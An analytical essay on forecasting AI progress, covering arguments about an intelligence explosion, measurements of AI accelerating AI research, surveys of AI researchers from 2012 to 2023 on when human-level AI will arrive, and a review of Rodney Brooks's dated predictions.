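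Language models are a more revealing case than Go, which is unusually favourable because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. They support Chollet's view that intelligence draws heavily on culture, because most of their knowledge comes from human writing. But a training run takes only months to absorb what a civilisation wrote over millennia, so dependence on culture has not kept progress slow.

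Yudkowsky answered the claim about linear progress by pointing to the world economy, which reinforces its own growth and has grown exponentially. He agreed that science has recently advanced at a roughly linear pace and blamed human bureaucracy. The economy is a good counterexample to Chollet's claim that self-reinforcing systems can't grow exponentially, but it isn't evidence that AI will grow faster than exponentially.

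Chollet made his better argument in a later interview on the AI Podcast. He accepted that recursive self-improvement is real, but said it doesn't usually lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Thorstad calculates that if nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the rest can't, the whole process can never be more than ten times as fast. If AI did that nine-tenths a hundred times faster, the whole process would be about nine times as fast.

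The equation for *I* leaves out bottlenecks. AI researchers need computing power for their experiments, and cleverer researchers don't automatically have more of it. Even Yudkowsky guessed that if researchers' minds ran a thousand times faster, progress would speed up perhaps fiftyfold, because their computers would not speed up as much.

The equation also assumes that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice someone has to train a new model first, which can take months. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the "generation time", and shows that capability can't become infinite at a definite date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the earlier example, if *p* is 1.5 but improvements take effect only once a year, *I* is about 53 after twenty years instead of infinite. It passes 1,000 four years later, so growth is still explosive.

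Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay, and the chip production loop has the longest because expanding production requires new factories. If software improvements alone were too weak to cause an explosion, improvements in chips might make up the difference, but the explosion would be slower.

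### How much AI speeds up AI research

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters about these effects. The main question concerned "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration.

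The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. METR then asked them to suppose that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The experts, however, thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

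The two groups disagreed far more about society. For each of the survey's four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a single year, the superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. METR calls the survey a pilot, and only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. The survey also collected opinions about a speed-up of a particular size, so it provides little evidence about *p*. But it suggests that people can largely agree about acceleration in the laboratory and still disagree about its effects outside.

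The speed-up has proved difficult to measure. METR (2026) reported in February that its latest experiment on software developers gave unreliable results, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed the people who gain most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

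METR turned to a survey instead, and in May it published the answers of 349 technical workers. Their median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure. METR (2026) asked one version of the question about several dates. Respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR suspected that the answers were too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

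The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's internal data, which METR examined for eleven weeks before publishing an assessment on 5 November (Zinner, 2026, *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*). Most of the METR staff who worked on it thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but were much less sure of the cause than of the acceleration itself. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. OpenAI has also found that coding agents speed up its research, though its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes their performance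 as uneven.

These results are evidence against the view that AI can't contribute to its own improvement, but they are much less informative about the value of *p*. In the equation, any *p* above 0 makes progress faster as capability rises. A doubling in the speed of progress would mean that capability had risen fourfold if *p* is 0.5, twofold if *p* is 1, and about 1.6-fold if *p* is 1.5. To choose between these values, researchers would have to know how much capability rose over the same period, in units that everyone accepts.

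Part of the acceleration may also happen only once, because progress speeds up when AI takes over work that only people could do before, even if no further acceleration follows. According to Zinner, Anthropic's own technical reports had suggested a one-time jump from one exceptional model, Mythos Preview.

Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the doubling understates what AI is doing. Progress also depends on computing power and data, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase, so to double the speed of progress, AI must have made the research work itself far more than twice as fast. If the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have finished the atomic bomb in half the time. The argument is persuasive, but it also supports the sceptics, because if a very large increase in research work only doubles the speed of progress,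 bottlenecks of the kind Chollet described are already absorbing much of the gain.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That counts against a *p* far below 1, at least for now. It is weaker evidence on whether progress will keep accelerating over a much larger rise in capability, which was Thorstad's concern.

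Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026) thinks the company has already met it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That result depends almost entirely on the acceleration compounding, which a single doubling can't establish. Naam was still unconvinced in September. His *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) set out a sceptic's case less than six weeks before METR's assessment appeared.

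Several successive models would provide better evidence. If each one sped up research by more than the last while computing power grew no faster than before, a high *p* would become much more plausible. Ord warns that even this could not prove a runaway was under way, because *p* might later fall or rise. He suggests that governments require AI companies to report how long each generation of models takes to train, since a loop that still takes months can produce very fast growth but not infinite growth.

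## Surveys of AI and robotics researchers, 2012 to 2023

The 2009 AAAI panel had 25 members and gave no dates, so it could not show when AI researchers in general expected human-level AI. Between 2012 and 2023, several teams asked hundreds, and eventually thousands, of researchers to estimate dates and probabilities for its arrival. The newest published answers date from October 2023. They are best read as a record of what researchers believed at the time, because AI has changed a great deal since.

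### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to 549 people, and 170 replied. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents chose the years by which they thought HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The table gives the median year for each group.

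| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

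The overall figure of 2040 depends heavily on attendees of the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. People went to the AGI conferences because they wanted AI research to aim directly at general intelligence, and they could be expected to think it was fairly close. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that two of the groups attended, which probably explains why those groups were more willing to reply.

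The averages leave out people who answered "never", who made up 4% of responses to the 50% question and 16.5% to the 90% question. Counting them would probably move the 90% date past 2075.

Respondents expected the step beyond HLMI to take much longer than the hours Vinge had imagined. Assuming HLMI existed, they gave a median probability of 10% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and 75% within thirty years. The most-cited authors gave 5% and 50%.

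Müller and Bostrom also asked which lines of research would contribute most to HLMI. Respondents chose cognitive science most often, at 48%, followed by artificial neural networks at 40%, faster hardware at 37% and large datasets at 36%, although the last three together produced today's leading systems. Many researchers evidently shared Paul Allen's view that AI would need a better understanding of the mind. Almost half of the AGI group chose copying a brain in software, but none of the most-cited authors did.

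Earlier polls do not support the common belief that AI researchers have always expected success in about twenty years. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll published in 1973 by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, in which only 18% of 67 computer scientists expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years and 44% chose fifty years or more. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 participants said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years. Simulating "every aspect" of human intelligence is a harder target than the "most professions" of the 2012 survey, so the difference in answers doesn't show that opinion changed.

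### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Bostrom used these results in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he warned that a machine far more intelligent than people could be catastrophic. Oren Etzioni, a member of the 2009 panel, doubted that the respondents represented the field. In March 2016 he sent a single question to 193 AAAI Fellows, distinguished researchers chosen by the society, asking when they thought superintelligence would arrive. He used Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

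Eighty Fellows replied, including Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, they answered as follows:

- in the next 10 years: 0%
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Etzioni reported the results in MIT Technology Review. He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

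Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked whether AI was a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about the consequences, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was very worried. Bostrom also expected a long wait, because he thought the surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

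Dafoe and Russell were right that a late date doesn't imply a lack of concern, just as someone can worry about the climate in 2060. But their evidence of concern was thin, because only 29 of the most-cited authors had replied to Müller and Bostrom's survey. Dafoe and Russell's detailed comparison found that the two surveys had similar results, according to FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, where Dafoe was a research associate. Etzioni conceded little of their argument in his answer, but he apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

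The first ten years covered by Etzioni's poll ended in March 2026 without superintelligence, as all eighty Fellows had expected. A sizeable minority of them rejected the possibility itself, which almost none of the critics in the published debates did. With only four options to choose from, the Fellows who voted "never" could not say whether they thought superintelligence was impossible or only that people would never build it.

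### Walsh asks the roboticists

Toby Walsh suspected that enthusiasts for AGI had made Müller and Bostrom's dates too early. In January and February 2017 he put their HLMI question, with the same definition, to three groups:

- 200 authors from two leading AI conferences
- 101 roboticists, who were either authors from a leading robotics conference or Fellows in the robotics society of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body
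- 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked AI and robotics researchers which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. The list came from a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who had classed 37 of the 70 as at risk. They used these classifications to train a program, which produced the well-known estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk.

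| Group | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Occupations at risk (mean, of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 | 31.1 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 | 29.0 |
| Readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 | 36.5 |

Walsh found hardly any difference between the forecasts of roboticists and other AI researchers, even though many prominent sceptics are roboticists. The roboticists thought slightly fewer occupations were at risk, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.096). They gave a slightly earlier date for a 10% chance of HLMI.

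The four-year difference between 2061 and 2065 means very little, because Walsh interpolated both figures between 2050 and 2075. Respondents could choose only 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" or "never". His 90% dates for the experts are even less reliable, because they fall after 2100, the last year on the list. To get 2109 or 2118, he must have assumed some date for "after 2100", which the paper does not give.

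The samples have weaknesses too. Walsh does not report how many experts he contacted, so the response rate is unknown. He kept sending questionnaires to roboticists until at least 100 had answered. The readers reached the survey through a link at the end of an article about a program beating some of the world's best poker players. The article also described Frey and Osborne's report, and it probably made rapid automation seem plausible. The readers were also young and well educated, and more than a third of the site's readers were Australian, so they do not represent the general public.

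A gap of more than twenty years at the 50% level is still too large for the coarse options to explain. Walsh's experts also gave later dates than the most-cited authors whom Müller and Bostrom surveyed, who gave 2050 under the same definition. The AGI enthusiasts therefore explain only part of the difference between the two surveys.

Walsh concluded that the public expected progress too soon, and he named manipulation, common-sense reasoning and understanding natural language as fundamental obstacles. Progress on language was much faster than this implied, and ChatGPT appeared less than six years later. The dates by which the experts saw a 50% chance are still decades away, so it is too early to say whether their forecasts or the public's were closer.

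### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest series of surveys. In 2016 she and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and received 352 responses. They repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, when they added four more publication venues and received 2,778 responses.

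*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did. It requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, whereas Müller and Bostrom required them only to do most jobs as well as a typical person. Someone could consistently expect machines to meet the looser definition by 2040 and the stricter one only in 2060. Putting the HLMI dates from different surveys on one chart is therefore misleading.

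Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about the full automation of labor, which concerns occupations rather than tasks. For both questions, they told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
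| Full automation of labor, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The even-chance date for HLMI moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT. Over those fourteen months, the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The new venues did not cause the shift, since in 2023 people who had published at the original two conferences and people who hadn't gave even-chance dates for HLMI about three months apart.

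### How three answers become a date

Nobody in the survey gave the answer "2047". Grace and colleagues arrived at it in four steps:

1. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090.
2. The team fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. It gives that person's probability for every year.
3. For each year, they took the average of everyone's probabilities.
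4. They read off the year in which the average reached 50%.

An average of 50% doesn't mean that researchers typically thought the chances were even. If half of them were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047 and the other half were certain that it wouldn't, the average would also be 50%.

Tom Adamczewski re-examined these steps for AI Impacts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). He pointed out that a gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. However, the combined result barely changed when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly.

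The averaging in step 3 makes much more difference. Taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean lowers the combined probability for early years, because a minority with high probabilities no longer pulls it up. It raises the probability for late years for the opposite reason. Adamczewski chose the median mainly for mathematical convenience and had very little confidence that it was better.

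### The same question in different words

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two questions about dates. They gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. They gave the other half fixed numbers of years and asked how likely HLMI would be by then. Because the assignment was random, the two halves would agree if respondents had settled views.

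They did not agree. Adamczewski's summary of the raw answers shows how:

- Given a probability of 50%, the median respondent said that HLMI would take 20 years.
- Given 20 years, the median respondent put the probability at 30%. It reached 50% only when the question specified 40 years.

After curve fitting, the even-chance date in the 2023 survey was about 2040 (17 years away) when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and about 2057 (34 years away) when they were given years and asked for probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Asking about fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, and nobody knows which wording is more accurate. The move towards earlier dates in 2023 holds with either wording, since even 34 years is less than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast.

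The 69-year gap between HLMI and the full automation of labor is larger and harder to excuse, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The gap exceeded sixty years in all three surveys. Respondents also expected HLMI to arrive before machines could replace AI researchers, although "every task" includes an AI researcher's work.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions produced different forecasts, but they mention two differences in presentation. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to consider four particular jobs and then name one that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is very hard to automate may well have made full automation seem further away.

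A larger sample can't fix this problem. With 2,778 respondents, the statistical error is small, but the choice of question still changes the forecast by most of a century. Writers can also pick the date they prefer. Adamczewski found that seven of 20 articles citing the 2023 results reported either date. Six gave only the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and one also gave the later date for full automation.

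Adamczewski therefore combined both questions, with equal weight, into a single forecast that gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This stops people from choosing whichever question suits them, but 2073 is a compromise between two sets of answers that can't both be right. The single forecast also hides deep disagreement among respondents, the middle half of whom gave probabilities for 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, he found one large cluster of answers near zero and another near certainty, with relatively few in between.

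In a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, rather than asking for a date. If someone had seen a quarter of the distance covered in five years, the rest would take fifteen more at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the HLMI question and far from the 93 years for full automation. This suggests that the HLMI answers are closer than the full-automation answers to what researchers inferred from their own work. But the projection is for single areas, and many could reach human level without any machine being able to do every task.

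### An even chance of an intelligence explosion

Respondents also judged how likely a version of Good's argument was to be broadly correct. According to this argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In all three surveys, the median respondent chose "about even chance", meaning 41% to 60%.

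The researchers were much more open-minded than the 2009 panel. But their answer did not change between 2016 and 2023, even though their predicted date for HLMI became fourteen years earlier. They apparently treated the timing of human-level AI and its consequences as separate questions, and ChatGPT changed their views on timing much more than on consequences.

Respondents answered two related questions more cautiously. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and an 80% chance after thirty years. For AI vastly better than people at every profession, the figures were 10% and 60%. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant thought an intelligence explosion was a serious possibility but did not expect one.

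A tenfold acceleration is also a weaker claim than a runaway. In Toby Ord's terms, progress could become ten times faster even if *p* were below 1, as long as capability rose far enough. Someone who agrees with most of Walsh's objections to the singularity could therefore still accept the argument in the survey.

### Who replied

Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part, and those with strong views about AI may have been the most likely to answer. To limit this bias, the team mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation and paid respondents $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Low response rates are also normal for mass mailings, and a 2003 analysis suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

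The team then compared 369 people who replied with 589 who didn't, using public information. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among those who replied, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. People in Asia replied somewhat less often than average, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a fully representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. The shortage of industry researchers could matter too, since some of them would have seen systems that their companies had not yet released.

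Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. It also means that most forecasts came from people who had not thought about the subject at length, which may be why the wording of the questions affected their answers so much.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a note on methods from October 2025, Grace answered critics who thought that people had skipped awkward questions or that the results were meant to please funders. She said that at least 90% of the people who saw each ordinary question answered it, and that 95% of participants reached the end. She thought people who work on AI safety were probably more likely to take part, but were too few to change the results much. She also said that much of the funders' money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. These are good answers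 to doubts about the sample, but Grace did not claim that the forecasts were accurate, and called them rough estimates.

The same note mentions a fourth survey, carried out in 2024, with results "coming soon". AAAI's 2025 survey did not ask for dates, but the Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts through a monthly panel since 2025.

### Milestones that have come due

Grace and her colleagues also asked about narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts can already be compared with events, while most of the dates for human-level AI cannot be checked for decades. They counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could take less than a year to build a system that does it.

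Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the earliest set of forecasts in March 2023. By his count, the experts had expected AI to reach nine milestones by then, and it had reached ten. He gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.19. This score is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Perfect forecasts score 0 and always saying 50% scores 0.25, so the experts did modestly better than someone who always says 50%. They would have scored 0.26 if they had predicted that everything would take 1.5 times as long, and 0.27 if they had predicted that everything would come sooner by the same factor.

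This is a respectable result, though Levermore admits that deciding whether AI had reached a milestone was partly subjective. He also cautions that accuracy over a few years may be weak evidence of accuracy over decades.

Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues had already asked about in 2016 than respondents had given then, even though AI had improved a great deal. In the summer of 2022, they still thought AI was about five years from doing several tasks that ChatGPT could do when it came out that November.

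The 2023 forecasts for software were fairly accurate. Respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or improve an existing language model after a one-sentence instruction. Today's AI agents can handle software jobs of this size, so both tasks probably became feasible by 2026.

The forecasts for mathematics were far too late. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce theorems worthy of top journals or solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. They expected the open problem to take even longer than HLMI, until after 2047. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, appeared with the help of AI in November 2026. The survey required the machine to work without further human input, so the proof may not strictly qualify, depending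 on how much people contributed. But AI had settled other famous problems in the preceding weeks, including the Unique Games Conjecture, and a forecast in the late 2040s now looks wrong by about two decades.

Respondents expected AI to have at least an even chance of doing all but six of the 39 tasks within ten years. Five of the six involved science or mathematics, and the other was wiring a new house. Respondents thought AI would take longer to replicate a published machine-learning study than to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant. Moravec had ranked these abilities the other way round in his picture of a slowly flooding landscape. On mathematics, at least, his ranking proved more accurate than the average researcher's forecast in 2023.

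Respondents may have overrated the difficulty of the work they knew best. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, 91 answers fell under "Computer and Mathematical", more than under any other category.

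## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks, whose 2008 essay described AI arriving gradually, has published dozens of dated predictions under his own name and reviews them every January, whereas most survey respondents never have to defend their dates in public. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he joined MIT's faculty in 1984, directed its AI Lab and then its larger successor until 2007, and started several robot companies. One of them, iRobot, makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and by his count has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He therefore knows first-hand how much work it takes to turn a demonstration into a product. He also has a commercial interest, since his current company, Robust.AI, makes warehouse robots quite unlike the humanoid ones he criticises.

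### Seven common errors

Before making his own predictions, Brooks explained why he thought other people's went wrong. His essay, MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), begins with a news story that robots would take half of today's jobs within 10 to 20 years. In the story, the number of American grounds and maintenance workers fell from a million to 50,000. Brooks pointed out that no robots were doing this work and that nobody had realistically demonstrated one that could. He listed seven errors:

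1. *Overestimating and underestimating.* People expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. The satellite navigation system GPS came close to cancellation several times in the 1980s, and now helps to synchronise the American electricity grid.
2. *Imagining magic.* People who don't understand how a technology works can't tell where its limits are. If someone handed Isaac Newton an iPhone, he might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold, and fail to guess that it needs charging.
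3. *Mistaking performance for competence.* When a machine does one task well, people credit it with everything else that a person who did the task well could do.
4. *Suitcase words.* A word such as "learning" covers many different abilities, so a machine that has learned one thing sounds able to learn the rest.
5. *Exponentials.* People assume that whatever has been growing exponentially will continue to do so.
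6. *Hollywood scenarios.* People picture a superintelligent machine arriving in a world otherwise like today's. In reality, cruder machines would come first and people would adapt to them.
7. *Speed of deployment.* People expect new technology to spread much faster than it does.

Most of these errors concern when AI will arrive and how fast it will change the world. Brooks sounded less sure about whether human-level AI is possible than he had in 2008. He now wrote that nobody knew whether AGI could exist, using the term to mean autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world.

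Brooks's warning about magic is a good reply to the claim that AGI will be able to do anything. It doesn't affect Good's argument, which doesn't require a machine without limits.

### The Frisbee questions

Brooks illustrated the difference between performance and competence with a photograph. If a person says that it shows people playing Frisbee in a park, a listener can safely assume that they know what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw one, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. In 2017 a program could caption the photograph correctly but couldn't answer any of these questions, and could only label more photographs. Anyone who judged the program as they would judge a person would credit it with knowledge it didn't have.

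AI models now answer all of Brooks's questions easily, including whether the weather in the photograph is suitable for playing. His claim that machine learning needs "a custom learning structure for each new problem domain" no longer holds either, since the same language model can translate, write programs and prove theorems.

The error remains common. AI still fails at many routine freelance projects, but it is easy to assume otherwise because a person able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could presumably do much of that work.

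In his January 2025 scorecard, Brooks (2025) gave another example, Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously be better than them within five years. Brooks replied that the world needed more radiologists than ever. Radiologists use deep learning to notice things they might otherwise miss, but they also reason about what could have caused an anomaly.

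The same scorecard shows how someone can take the warning too far. A machine's weakness in one task is no better a guide to its other abilities than a strength is. Brooks wrote that language models are often "essentially looking up the question" in what they have absorbed from billions of examples, and that people mistake this for intelligence. But a model could not have looked up the proofs of 2026, because nobody had found them before.

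### Exponentials that stop

When Brooks was raising money for his laboratory at MIT, he used to show sponsors how much storage they could get in an iPod for $400 or less. It was 10 gigabytes in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. Doubling every year after that would have given about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017. The top iPhone that year had 256 gigabytes, and it cost much more than $400.

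The figures show only four doublings in five years. At that slower rate, storage would have doubled eight more times by 2017, reaching about 41,000 gigabytes. That is still 160 times what the iPhone had, so the example still holds.

Exponential growth in iPod storage ended because buyers had little reason to pay for more once an iPod could hold all the music, apps, photos and videos that a reasonable person owned, not because storage had reached a physical limit. Brooks concluded in MIT Technology Review that an exponential can end either at a physical limit or when further growth is no longer worth the money.

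He also explained why computer chips had improved for so long. A circuit only has to register whether a charge is present, and early chips used far more current than this required, so engineers could halve it many times. They can't keep shrinking a robot's motors in the same way, because a motor half the size can't lift the same load. This explanation is more useful than a general warning about exponentials, because it helps to identify which trends are likely to last. It suggests that robots' bodies will improve much more slowly than their software.

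Brooks applied the warning to AI less successfully. He wrote that the success of deep learning had taken 30 years and was "an isolated event". He expected other sudden advances, perhaps from neglected areas of research, but said that no law determined how often they would come. They came quickly, and largely from deep learning itself, which within nine years had produced language models, agents that complete long software tasks, and proofs of famous conjectures.

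By August 2026, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks was describing a "gold rush phase" in which major improvements to an established idea arrive about every six months. That is a much better description of the past few years, and it is hard to reconcile with an isolated event. He is still right that nothing guarantees the next improvement, but he has been too quick to expect the improvements to stop. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes his warning that another AI winter might be "just around the corner", and almost three years later it has not arrived.

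### Why deployment is slow

Brooks argues that new hardware is deployed more slowly than new software. A company such as Facebook can release new features almost hourly, because another copy of a program costs next to nothing and engineers can withdraw a faulty one. Hardware is expensive to replace, so its owners keep it. The US Air Force introduced its current B-52 bomber in 1961 and expects to fly it until at least 2040. Many of the ordinary cars bought in 2017 will also still be on the road in 2040, which limits how soon all cars can drive themselves.

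Factories illustrate the problem. Most run on programmable logic controllers, which began replacing electromechanical relays in 1968, and engineers still program these controllers as if they were networks of relays. To change how a factory works, consultants spend weeks studying the existing setup and designing a new one, and then tradespeople rewire the factory. One major manufacturer told Brooks it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years. On the day he wrote his essay, Tesla was advertising for technicians to work on such controllers.

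Even software can spread slowly when many organisations have to change together. Engineers expected a new system of internet addresses, IPv6, to replace the old one by about 2003, but in 2024 the old system still carried more than half of all traffic.

Brooks's own list of surprises includes an important exception, the rapid growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. When he made his predictions, the rocket had launched 46 times in eight years. Eight years later the total was 582, an increase that Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, describes as a very high growth rate for any complex technology.

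About half of those launches were for SpaceX itself, so the company did not have to wait for cautious customers. AI companies are in a similar position when they use their own models for research. Slow deployment is therefore a strong argument against rapid economic transformation, but a much weaker one against recursive self-improvement, which can start inside a single company.

### The predictions of January 2018

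On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dates of his own. Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, presented them as a continuation of his point about deployment. He later recalled, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), that the press and public had been drawing conclusions from hype, for example that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs or that people would soon begin building a refuge on Mars. His predictions cover self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. They use three labels:

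- *NET 2028* ("no earlier than") means that something will not happen before 2028.
- *BY 2027* means that it will happen by 2027.
- *NIML* ("not in my lifetime") means that it will not happen before 2050.

Brooks promised to review the list every 1 January for 32 years, until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. As each date passes, he marks the prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He almost included a date for Bitcoin's fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies.

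In mid-2026, Brooks retired the long tables and marked seven predictions before their dates had arrived (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026). Nineteen remain open. The table below gives six of the original predictions.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Brooks counts large language models and considers himself right |
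| A driverless taxi service in one major US city with any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area | NET 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service resembles this, but people help the cars remotely |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo was in 14 cities in September |
| A robot that can find its way around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | Lab demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No lab demonstration by mid-2026, according to Brooks |
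| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | Lab demonstration NET 2023, in use 2025 | Brooks considers himself too optimistic |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |

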